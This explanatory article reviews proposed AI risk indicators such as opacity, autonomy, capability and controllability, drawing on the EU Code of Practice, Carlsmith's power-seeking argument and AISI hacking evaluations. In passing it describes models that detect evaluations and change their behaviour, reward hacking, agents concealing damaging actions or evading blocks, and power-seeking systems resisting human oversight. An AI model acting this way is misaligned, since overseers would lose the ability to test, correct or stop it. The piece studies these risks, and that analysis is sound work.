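# Features that make AI systems more or less risky: the evidence on opacity, autonomy, capability, controllability and other risk indicators

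## What a risk indicator is, and the eight properties proposed

A risk indicator is an observable property of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people use to estimate how likely the system is to cause harm, or how severe the harm would be. Regulators want such indicators to decide which systems need strict rules, insurers to set premiums, auditors to know where to look, and developers to judge whether a model is ready for release. Other fields have long used risk indicators. Engineers close a bridge when they find dangerous cracks, and doctors treat high blood pressure to prevent strokes. The practice is new for AI systems, and specialists disagree about which properties deserve attention. The eight main candidates are opacity, interpretability, autonomy, hallucination, alignment with human intent and values, frontier capability, independent safety review and controllability.

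The standard definition of risk in safety engineering is the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the international standards for machinery and medical devices also draw on. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) illustrates the definition with volcanoes. A huge but extremely rare eruption can carry less risk than a moderate, frequent one.

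Zanotti and his co-authors then split risk into hazard (the source of the harm), exposure (the people and things it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them). Each part has its own remedies. A ban on asbestos removes a hazard, an age limit on a social network reduces exposure, and a spam filter makes users less vulnerable. The distinction matters for AI because a minor fault in a system with a hundred million users can do more damage than a serious fault in a system with fifty users. Someone who examines only the model learns about the hazard but little about exposure or vulnerability.

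### Causes, indicators and safeguards

Debates about AI risk often confuse causes of harm, indicators of harm and safeguards against it. In driving, worn brakes are a cause of crashes. Speeding tickets are an indicator that insurers can use, because drivers who get more tickets tend to crash more, even though the tickets don't cause the crashes. A seat belt is a safeguard because it makes injuries less severe. One property can have two roles, as when an inspector measures worn brakes and they become an indicator as well as a cause.

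Confusing these roles leads to bad decisions. Erasing the tickets from a driver's record makes nobody safer, and a regulator who orders developers to change a property that merely accompanies harm may not reduce the harm. A careless analyst could also conclude that guards cause accidents, because the most dangerous machines in a factory usually have the most guards. Independent review of AI models, another safeguard, could be misread in the same way. Under the European rules described below, a developer may skip outside evaluation for a model that is no riskier than one already judged acceptable. The models that outsiders do examine will therefore tend to be the riskier ones, even if the examination works well.

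Safeguards can also fail. Steimers and Schneider warn that a human supervisor does not necessarily make an automated system less risky, and may add risks by reacting slowly or misunderstanding the situation. Campos and five co-authors (2025) therefore propose that AI developers track both key risk indicators, which are proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the mitigations work. For example, a model's score on a test of hacking skill would be a key risk indicator, and the share of hacking requests that a filter stops would be a key control indicator.

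### What a good indicator needs

A good indicator must be measurable before the harm happens, which is difficult for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that many harms emerge only after other firms have built a model into their products, that databases of past incidents are not representative, and that many safeguards have no sustained track record in use. An indicator also needs a threshold to show which reading should stop a release. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' safety policies, one policy scored 0% on this point because it named several public tests as sources of early warning but attached no number to any of them.

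The indicator must also track the harm. For this, a test has to measure the property it is named after, which researchers call construct validity, and that property has to correlate with harm. Tests fail the first requirement more often than one might expect. A model's score on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, could be taken to measure a single trait, the tendency to refuse such requests. But *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that several separate traits predicted models' responses far better than one did. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks (standardised tests of models) and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. In some cases, tests with a similar format agreed more than tests of the same concept.

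Researchers have given less attention to how a system's properties lead to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 166 relied mainly or wholly on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of severity, although risk depends on severity as well as likelihood. The paper adds that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

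Risk also depends on exposure, which here means how often a subject comes up. In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model from the developer Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content was more than a hundred times as common as self-harm. Multiplying each failure rate by how often the subject comes up gives roughly one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its own inputs give this one.) These figures estimate only how often failures occur, not how bad each one would be.

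Finally, an indicator must be hard for developers to game. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Some tests already reward strategies that require no judgement. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, answering "unsafe" every time scored higher than five of the systems that *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined. Models can also make a test unreliable without their developers' help. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Some properties are much harder to game than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model to refuse the requests on a known test, but an auditor with access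 can check the model's permissions directly.

### The eight properties

Some of the eight properties belong mainly to the model. A model has frontier capability if it is at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Capability here means what a model can do when someone makes it try. A model that can coach a student through university chemistry has knowledge that a poisoner could also use. Hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as when a travel assistant gives the departure time of a train that does not run.

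Alignment is agreement between what a system pursues and what people intend or value, but intent and values can conflict. If a landlord asks an AI system to reject every applicant of a certain religion and it does so, the system is aligned with the landlord's intent but badly misaligned with the values behind anti-discrimination law.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings well enough to explain or predict its behaviour. A credit score that adds points for steady income and subtracts them for missed payments is highly interpretable, because a clerk can redo the sum by hand. Opacity is the difficulty of knowing why a system produced an output, whatever the cause. A bank's loan program is opaque to an applicant who is turned down and cannot find out which fact decided it. The two are not exact opposites, because a bank might keep a simple formula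 secret. The system would then be interpretable to the bank's staff but still opaque to the applicant.

Autonomy and controllability depend on the deployment as much as on the model. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. An e-mail assistant that drafts replies has little autonomy, and one that also sends them has more. Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct, stop or withdraw a system, now and in the future. A shop manager who can stop an AI ordering system may still be unable to do without it if the shop has dismissed everyone who knew how to place orders.

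Independent safety review is an assessment by people whom the developer neither employs nor can overrule. It is a property of the organisation around the system, so two identical copies of a model can differ in whether they have been reviewed, even though their capability is the same. Any link between review and risk is therefore indirect, and depends on what the reviewers find and whether anyone acts on it.

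### The European list of risk sources

The most detailed official attempt to sort such properties is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and independent experts drafted the Code to help developers meet them. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code was published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, and has signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Appendix 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources as "systemic risk sources".

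A propensity is what a model tends to do, given what it can do. An affordance is what the deployment lets it do, which depends on its tools, permissions, users and supervision. For a bookkeeper, knowing how to forge a signature is a capability, being inclined to forge one is a propensity, and having access to the company chequebook is an affordance, and employers worry most when all three are present.

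| Property | Belongs mainly to | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Model and developer | Affordances and other sources: "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" |
| Interpretability | Model | The same entry, which concerns its absence |
| Autonomy | Model and deployment | Capabilities: "capabilities to operate autonomously"; affordances: "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" |
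| Hallucination | Model | Propensities, in one entry with misinformation and obscured sources |
| Alignment | Model | Propensities: separate entries for misalignment with human intent and with human values |
| Frontier capability | Model | No entry of its own; a condition for a risk to count as systemic |
| Independent safety review | Organisation | Not a risk source; a duty under Appendix 3.5 |
| Controllability | Model and deployment | No single entry; its loss is a specified risk in Appendix 1.4 |

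Autonomy appears twice because a model's ability to work alone is separate from its permission to do so. A model may be able to work alone for a day but be used in a product where a person approves every step, while a much weaker model may have unrestricted access to a company's files. The ability depends mostly on the developer and has to be measured with a test. The permission can be checked in the settings, and the customer can often change it in an afternoon. Anyone who reports a single figure for "autonomy" has to say which of these it describes, because one can be low while the other is high.

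Opacity is an odder fit among the affordances, because a lack of explainability is not something that a deployment lets a model do. It is listed there only because the drafters widened the heading to include other model properties and the context of release. The heading also covers items such as weak security and the number of users.

Under the Code, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to frontier, or "high-impact", capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities based on the amount of computation used to train it. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the presumption could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

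One of the four risks that every developer concerned must assess is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Poor controllability is close to being that harm itself, so finding that the two go together would teach us little. Appendix 1.3 also lists more useful precursors of loss of control, including the capability to evade human oversight and the propensity to resist changes to a model's goals. Controllability can be a real indicator for a different harm, such as a cyberattack that nobody manages to halt.

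Developers must have qualified outside evaluators review a model unless it is comparable to one already judged acceptable or a proper search finds no such evaluators. If the search finds none, developers must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. On this view, a missing review adds uncertainty about a model's risk without making the model more dangerous.

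The European Commission's glossary defines a risk source as a factor that "might give rise to" systemic risk, alone or together with others. Appendix 1.3 describes its entries as potential sources and gives them no weights, and the list is not presented as complete. It is best read as a list of suspected causes, since a factor's inclusion does not show that it predicts harm.

### An earlier list from occupational safety

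Three years before the Code, Steimers and Schneider, who work at the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, drew up a list of eight risk sources with workplaces and machines in mind. The three ethical sources are fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The five that concern reliability and robustness are the complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity.

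Opacity and autonomy are on both lists, though Steimers and Schneider assume that more autonomy means less human control. The Code allows for a model that can act alone under close supervision, which fits current systems better. The 2022 list has no entry for hallucination or general capability. It covers alignment only in passing, under task complexity, as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The paper's example is a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, so it follows them around and misses critical events elsewhere. These gaps are understandable in a list made for systems that do one job, such as controlling a robot arm.

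Technological maturity, one of their entries, deserves more attention than it gets in the Code. It refers to how long a technique has proved itself in use, and frontier models have almost none by definition. Such models may therefore be risky partly because they are new, separately from what they can do.

Steimers and Schneider also checked their list against fatal accidents. They asked whether a risk assessment based on the list would have had to address the technical faults that investigators later found. It would have had to address all of them except weak hardware, which they then added to the list. This is useful evidence that the list is fairly complete. It cannot show that the items predict accidents, because they did not look at similar systems that had run without one. If most systems of a given kind are hard to explain, most of those involved in fatal accidents will be too, even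 if being hard to explain does not make accidents more likely.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing prediction in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They combined measurements of several properties into one score for each of 13 models and compared the scores with how often the models failed in simulated scenarios. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, and capability alone did not explain the differences. However, the failures were simulated, and the same team designed both the score and the scenarios.

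Other evidence on the eight properties comes from theory, benchmarks and controlled trials, staged tests of models, experiments with people, records of systems in use, case reports of incidents, field studies of review, and surveys of experts and the public. Some of it concerns real harm, and some concerns only a stand-in for harm, such as a wrong answer or an expert's worry. For each kind of evidence, the question is whether it shows that the property predicts harm, and if so, which harm.

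## Theory: how each property could cause or prevent harm

A simple formula shows where each property could raise or lower harm. It multiplies four factors:

Expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a harmful action × chance that nobody catches it in time × loss per uncaught action

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) to pay its suppliers. The agent handles 10,000 invoices a year and makes a harmful payment on 0.1% of them, which is ten. The accounts staff fail to catch 20% of those in time, which leaves two, each costing $50,000. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.1% × 20% × $50,000 = $100,000 a year.

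To block a bad payment, staff have to notice it and then stop it. Interpretability mostly helps with noticing, and controllability with stopping. If staff noticed nine of the ten bad payments and stopped eight of those nine, 20% would get through. If a clearer record of the agent's reasons let them notice all ten, and they still stopped eight in every nine, about 11% would get through. To reduce that further, they would need a better way to stop payments, such as a day's delay before the money leaves.

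| Property | Factors it mainly moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Chance of not catching | Staff who cannot see why the system acted find errors late or never |
| Interpretability | Chance of a harmful action; chance of not catching | Developers can find a flaw before release, and staff can spot an odd reason for an action |
| Autonomy | Number of tasks; chance of not catching | The system does more work, and people look at fewer of its steps |
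| Hallucination | Chance of a harmful action; chance of not catching | A false statement leads to a wrong action, and confident wording discourages checking |
| Alignment with intent | Chance of a harmful action | Lower with a well-meaning user, higher with a malicious one |
| Alignment with values | Chance of a harmful action | Lower with both kinds of user, if the system refuses malicious requests |
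| Frontier capability | All four | Fewer mistakes, but more tasks, larger losses and work that is harder to check |
| Independent safety review | None directly | Reviewers find faults, which the developer may then fix |
| Controllability | Chance of not catching; loss | People can stop an action, or withdraw the system before the damage spreads |

Capability is the hardest property to classify because it can both reduce and increase harm. Suppose the company buys a more capable agent that makes harmful payments half as often, on 0.05% of invoices. Because it performs better, the managers give it 20,000 invoices, including large contracts on which an uncaught error costs $150,000. If the staff still miss 20% of the bad payments, the expected harm is 20,000 × 0.05% × 20% × $150,000 = $300,000. The expected harm per invoice has risen from $10 to $15 even though the error rate has halved, so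 the error rate alone would be a misleading measure of safety.

Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that more powerful technology magnifies both design errors and human failures. He compares an angry man who has only his fists with the same man holding a machine gun. This argument concerns the last factor, the loss, and it holds even if the technology never malfunctions.

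The formula multiplies averages, which works only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose nine of the company's ten harmful payments would cost $1,000 each and the tenth $491,000. The average is still $50,000, and if the staff miss two payments at random, the expected loss is still $100,000. But if they always miss the big one and one of the small ones, the loss is $492,000, although every average in the formula is the same. This could happen if large payments go through a separate system that nobody checks, or if an agent conceals its most damaging actions.

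Theory can therefore identify a mechanism, such as confident wording discouraging checking, or an interaction, such as the one between the size of a loss and the chance of missing it. But it cannot show how large these effects are. The 0.1% and 20% above are made up, and only measurement could replace them with real figures.

### Properties that are dangerous together

The best-known argument about how these properties interact concerns the largest possible losses. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether AI systems could permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning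 means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

The argument depends on all three properties. A system that sought power but had no useful skills would be easy to stop. A system that doesn't pursue objectives has no use for power, and one without strategic awareness would not recognize that power could help. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner, because it doesn't write the plan to further its own objective.

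Carlsmith then argues in six steps. First, it will become possible and affordable to build such systems. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of these power-seeking systems will be used and will do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

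An ordinary accident such as radioactive contamination can be hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. An agent that had a use for power would have a reason to keep people from noticing or stopping it, and the more it stood to gain, the stronger that reason would be. In the formula, the chance of not catching an action would therefore rise with the loss, as in the example of the hidden large payment. A company that measured how often its staff caught minor errors would learn little about how often they would catch an action like this.

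Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gave the first step a probability of about 65%, so his original estimate implies roughly 8% for the other five steps together, given the first. He calls the figure subjective and highly unstable, and its doubling in about a year supports that description. The estimate helps identify which step a critic rejects, but it is too unreliable for setting an insurance premium.

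Carlsmith also acknowledges that concepts such as "planning" and "objective" are vague, and he considers this one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. Developers might also not need such systems, since translating languages or classifying proteins doesn't seem to require strategic awareness. The doubt about need is weaker than it was in 2021, at least for planning, because companies now sell agents designed to plan and carry out long tasks. Whether these agents would seek power is still an open question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for loss of control as only "weakly plausible", but add that this doesn't refute the theory.

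The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Carlsmith requires strategic awareness instead of generality, though a system could hardly understand power without knowing about many subjects.

Aguirre's version is easier to turn into rules. He proposes that developers of systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if nobody can prove negligence. Systems that lack one of these properties would face ordinary fault-based liability. Examples are a self-driving car (autonomous but narrow), a modest personal assistant (general and autonomous but not very intelligent), and a highly intelligent question-answering system that cannot act by itself.

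Systems that lack one or more of Aguirre's three properties can also do serious harm. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian, and a system that only answers questions can help a poisoner. Aguirre accepts this but thinks society can govern these harms as it does those of other powerful technologies. The three properties may therefore help predict loss of control and large-scale disruption, but they are much less useful for predicting everyday accidents or misuse.

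He also proposes limits on the computation that developers use to train and run AI systems, though he admits these would be imprecise. He writes that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Each step loses information, because a narrow model may use a great deal of computation, and a highly capable model may be in a product that lets it do very little.

Alignment interacts with capability too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example when it obediently helps a malicious user. A misaligned model is also not necessarily dangerous. The two problems combine when an autonomous model carries out much of a harmful task in pursuit of a goal its operators never intended. A low misalignment score is therefore reassuring about harm from unintended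 goals, but it doesn't show whether the model would help a malicious user.

### Handing over control

Carlsmith and Aguirre treat autonomy as one factor among several, while Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) treat it as the main one. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that risks to people rise as users give an agent more control, and that developers should not build agents that have full control.

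The scale has five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths a programmer has laid out. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

The step from the fourth level to the fifth matters most in their argument. Up to the fourth level, developers control all the code that an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent writes its own code and may find a way around the block that no developer foresaw. This mechanism is convincing because developers cannot check every action in advance if they cannot list the actions.

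The general claim that risk rises with autonomy has weaker support. Mitchell and her co-authors collected descriptions of agents from research, surveys, company case studies and news articles, then judged how increasing autonomy would affect 14 values. For nine of them, including privacy, safety and security, they concluded that risk grows. For the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they found that benefits could grow as well. These conclusions are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and one doesn't follow from the reasoning given. The paper marks the risk from humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy, but explains only that this risk exists at every level.

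The scale also mixes how freely an agent acts with how much it can affect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two, using "autonomy" for how far an agent works without its user and "agency" for its capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that does sums in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can browse the web, run programs and edit files but keeps asking its user for approval has more agency and less autonomy.

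This distinction changes which agents look risky. A coding assistant that writes and runs scripts on a sealed computer with no internet connection would be at or near the top of Mitchell's scale. A fourth-level agent with five fixed tools would be lower, even if one tool made bank transfers. Yet most companies would worry more about the second agent. In the formula, autonomy mostly affects whether someone catches a bad action, while the tools and permissions affect how much harm an uncaught action does, so an auditor needs to record both.

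Feng and colleagues, like the European Code, treat an agent's freedom to act alone as separate from its ability to do so. They describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user could have any of these roles with the same model and the same tools, depending on when the agent has to stop and ask. The obstacle to lowering autonomy is therefore more commercial than technical, because customers want agents that need less supervision for the benefits Mitchell lists.

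Mitchell and her colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The incident illustrates the third factor in the formula well, because the error was dangerous and people caught it in time. One incident cannot show how often people catch such errors. The staff involved also had training and a second source of information, and an office worker who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day may have neither.

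### Accidents that nobody can follow

Harm can also come from a system in which every part works as designed. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts interact in ways that the operators cannot follow, and tightly coupled when one event leads to the next so quickly or directly that nobody has time to step in.

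A hospital might use two AI agents, one that moves appointments when a doctor is ill and another that cancels patient transport for any appointment that has moved. Each would do its job, but patients whose appointments moved by only an hour would be left without a ride. A receptionist might notice the problem if the second agent waited until the evening to cancel transport, but if it cancelled within seconds, staff would first learn of the problem when a stranded patient called.

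Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI in 2018. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), he argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, their designers have competing objectives, and developers are racing one another. To reduce this risk, developers could make systems more interpretable, keep them out of functions that society depends on, or restrict their autonomy and speed.

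Perrow's theory is more specific about opacity than most lists of risk factors. It implies that opacity should matter most when events move fast, because operators then have no time to work out what is happening. People have months to question the advice of a slow, opaque system, such as one that recommends which roads to repair next year. A regulator applying this theory would therefore assess opacity and speed together.

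The remedies can also work against each other. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it does the reverse. If the hospital replaced its two agents with one, that agent could take transport into account when it moved an appointment, but a single fault could disrupt both services.

Perrow's theory has two problems as a guide to risk. It predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often, so a long run without accidents doesn't refute it. Perrow also thought it did not explain several famous disasters. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that he attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion to serious management failures. Inspecting only those systems' technical properties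 could have missed the main cause.

Later safety researchers have been less fatalistic than Perrow. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on systems safety, an engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson. Like Perrow, systems safety holds that accidents come from combinations of factors, but it treats hazardous states as something engineers can design out or recover from. The paper adds that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better performance. In the hospital example, making both agents more accurate would not help any patient, because neither agent made an error.

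Dietterich argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together have to work as a high-reliability organisation, a term for groups such as aircraft carrier crews that run dangerous operations with very few accidents. On this view, how a hospital trains its staff and handles near misses may predict harm better than any property of the model it bought.

### The dispute over opacity

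Perrow's argument concerns operators who have to react to events. A separate debate is about whether people should rely on an opaque model even when they have plenty of time to consider each decision.

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that opaque models, or black boxes, should not be used, at least when someone's liberty or health depends on the result. A common remedy is to keep the black box and add a second, simpler model that explains its decisions. Rudin objects that the explanations cannot always be right, because a simple model that matched the black box every time would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanations are right nine times in ten, a judge still cannot tell which ones are wrong.

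She proposes using models that are interpretable from the start, and argues that this does not usually reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or criminal record. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model made of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. A defendant can check those rules for mistakes, whereas a clerk's typing error can change a COMPAS score without anyone noticing.

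In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that carefully testing an AI system's accuracy on a specific task protects patients better than requiring an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because trials have shown what they do. Medicine also has a long history of treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out not to work. London warns that requiring explanations could cause deaths if it led hospitals to choose less accurate systems.

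London is right that opacity doesn't cause errors, since a model can be opaque and accurate, or simple and wrong. Rudin's strongest point is about catching errors in individual cases, which a trial doesn't help with. A patient who knows that a system is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether it is wrong about her. The two arguments therefore concern different factors in the formula, because testing estimates how often a system goes wrong, while interpretability helps someone notice when it has.

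Neither argument applies easily to frontier models. Nobody knows how to replace a large language model with three rules, so Rudin's remedy won't work for most of what these models do. London's comparison with drugs is also weaker here, because a drug trial tests one fixed substance for a stated purpose, while developers update AI models often and users give general-purpose agents tasks that no tester anticipated. Unlike a drug, some AI models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. Opacity matters more in these conditions because test results are a less reliable guide to what the system will do next.

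### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

Most of these arguments assume that examining an AI system can reveal something about its risk. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that examining the model alone rarely can. Its main example is phishing, in which criminals send e-mails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The e-mail may only mention a deadline and link to a page for details. The harmful content is on that page, which is not part of the model's input. To be sure that a model would never write a phishing e-mail, a developer would have to stop it from writing e-mails altogether.

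Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. Someone who wants to discourage vaccination can ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, without the model making an error or breaking a rule. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places such as e-mail scanners, and that developers should ask how much risk a model adds to what existing tools allow.

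They limit the claim more than the paper's title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They also name outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They agree that studying the model makes sense when the concern is people relying on flawed legal or medical advice. Measuring hallucination can therefore be useful even if their argument is entirely correct.

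Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. A stronger reply is that a capability can be a good indicator if it goes with more harm on average over the contexts in which people will use the model, even if it doesn't determine whether any particular use is harmful. Insurers use speeding tickets in the same way. Skill at breaking into computers, for example, is dangerous in many more contexts than skill at writing polite e-mails.

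The average depends on which contexts the model reaches, and that depends partly on how the developer releases it. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can watch for misuse and close accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a notable advantage of closed models, because it is far easier to spot a criminal from hundreds of requests than to judge each request alone. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy privately, where the developer can't see how it is used. Skilled users can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A dangerous capability then reaches every context, including those with no safeguards.

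*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context, with several tiers between fully open and fully closed. The same reasoning suggests that an insurer or regulator should treat a dangerous capability as a greater risk in a model with published weights than in one available only through a monitored service. The size of that difference depends on how well the monitoring works, but in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found that developers had disclosed too little for anyone to judge this.

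## Benchmarks and trials: frontier capability and hallucination

A dangerous capability can serve as a risk indicator only if someone can measure it. Nobody can observe general capability directly, so regulators and researchers use stand-ins: the amount of computation used to train a model, its combined score on many tests, or its score on a test of one dangerous skill. Testers measure hallucination by checking whether a model's statements are true, but two testers can rank the same models in opposite orders if they treat the answer "I don't know" differently.

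### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimate a model's total with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

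Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply, although the extra text would probably change the model's abilities very little.

Training compute is still a convenient indicator because developers can calculate it before training starts, without running dangerous tests, and coaching a model for a particular test doesn't change it. It also tracked capability closely in 2024, when Ren and colleagues combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. Among base models, which developers have not yet trained to chat, the rank correlation between compute and this score was 0.965.

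The threshold has become less suitable over time. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that 10^25 may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. Because it could soon cover hundreds of models, they suggested that the Commission raise it, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or add criteria that depend on capability.

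### A simulated attack on a company network

Testing a dangerous skill directly avoids having to guess a model's capability from what went into building it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

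In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* recorded the first complete takeovers, which an Anthropic model carried out. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Results published | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 runs |
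| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs |

Counting only complete takeovers hides some of the progress. Opus 4.6 never completed a takeover, but it averaged 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

Ten runs per model is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally skilled, chance would still give the newer one a lead this large nearly one time in five. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the newer version improved. It centres on the technology that controls industrial equipment. No model had completed it before the newer version, which did so in three of ten attempts.

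AISI also uses a set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, or grew almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

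These results suggest that hacking skill rises with general capability, because the newer and generally stronger models got further. AISI did not compare its results with an index of general capability, but Ren and colleagues did this for dangerous knowledge, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. More capable models scored higher, with correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Some of the correlation arises because MMLU, one of the tests in their capability score, also has questions on virology and computer security.

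A more capable model can therefore score worse on a safety test even if its developer was at least as careful. For example, Yu and colleagues note that a safety benchmark may rate GPT-5 below the far weaker GPT-2 because GPT-2 is not capable of helping to design a weapon.

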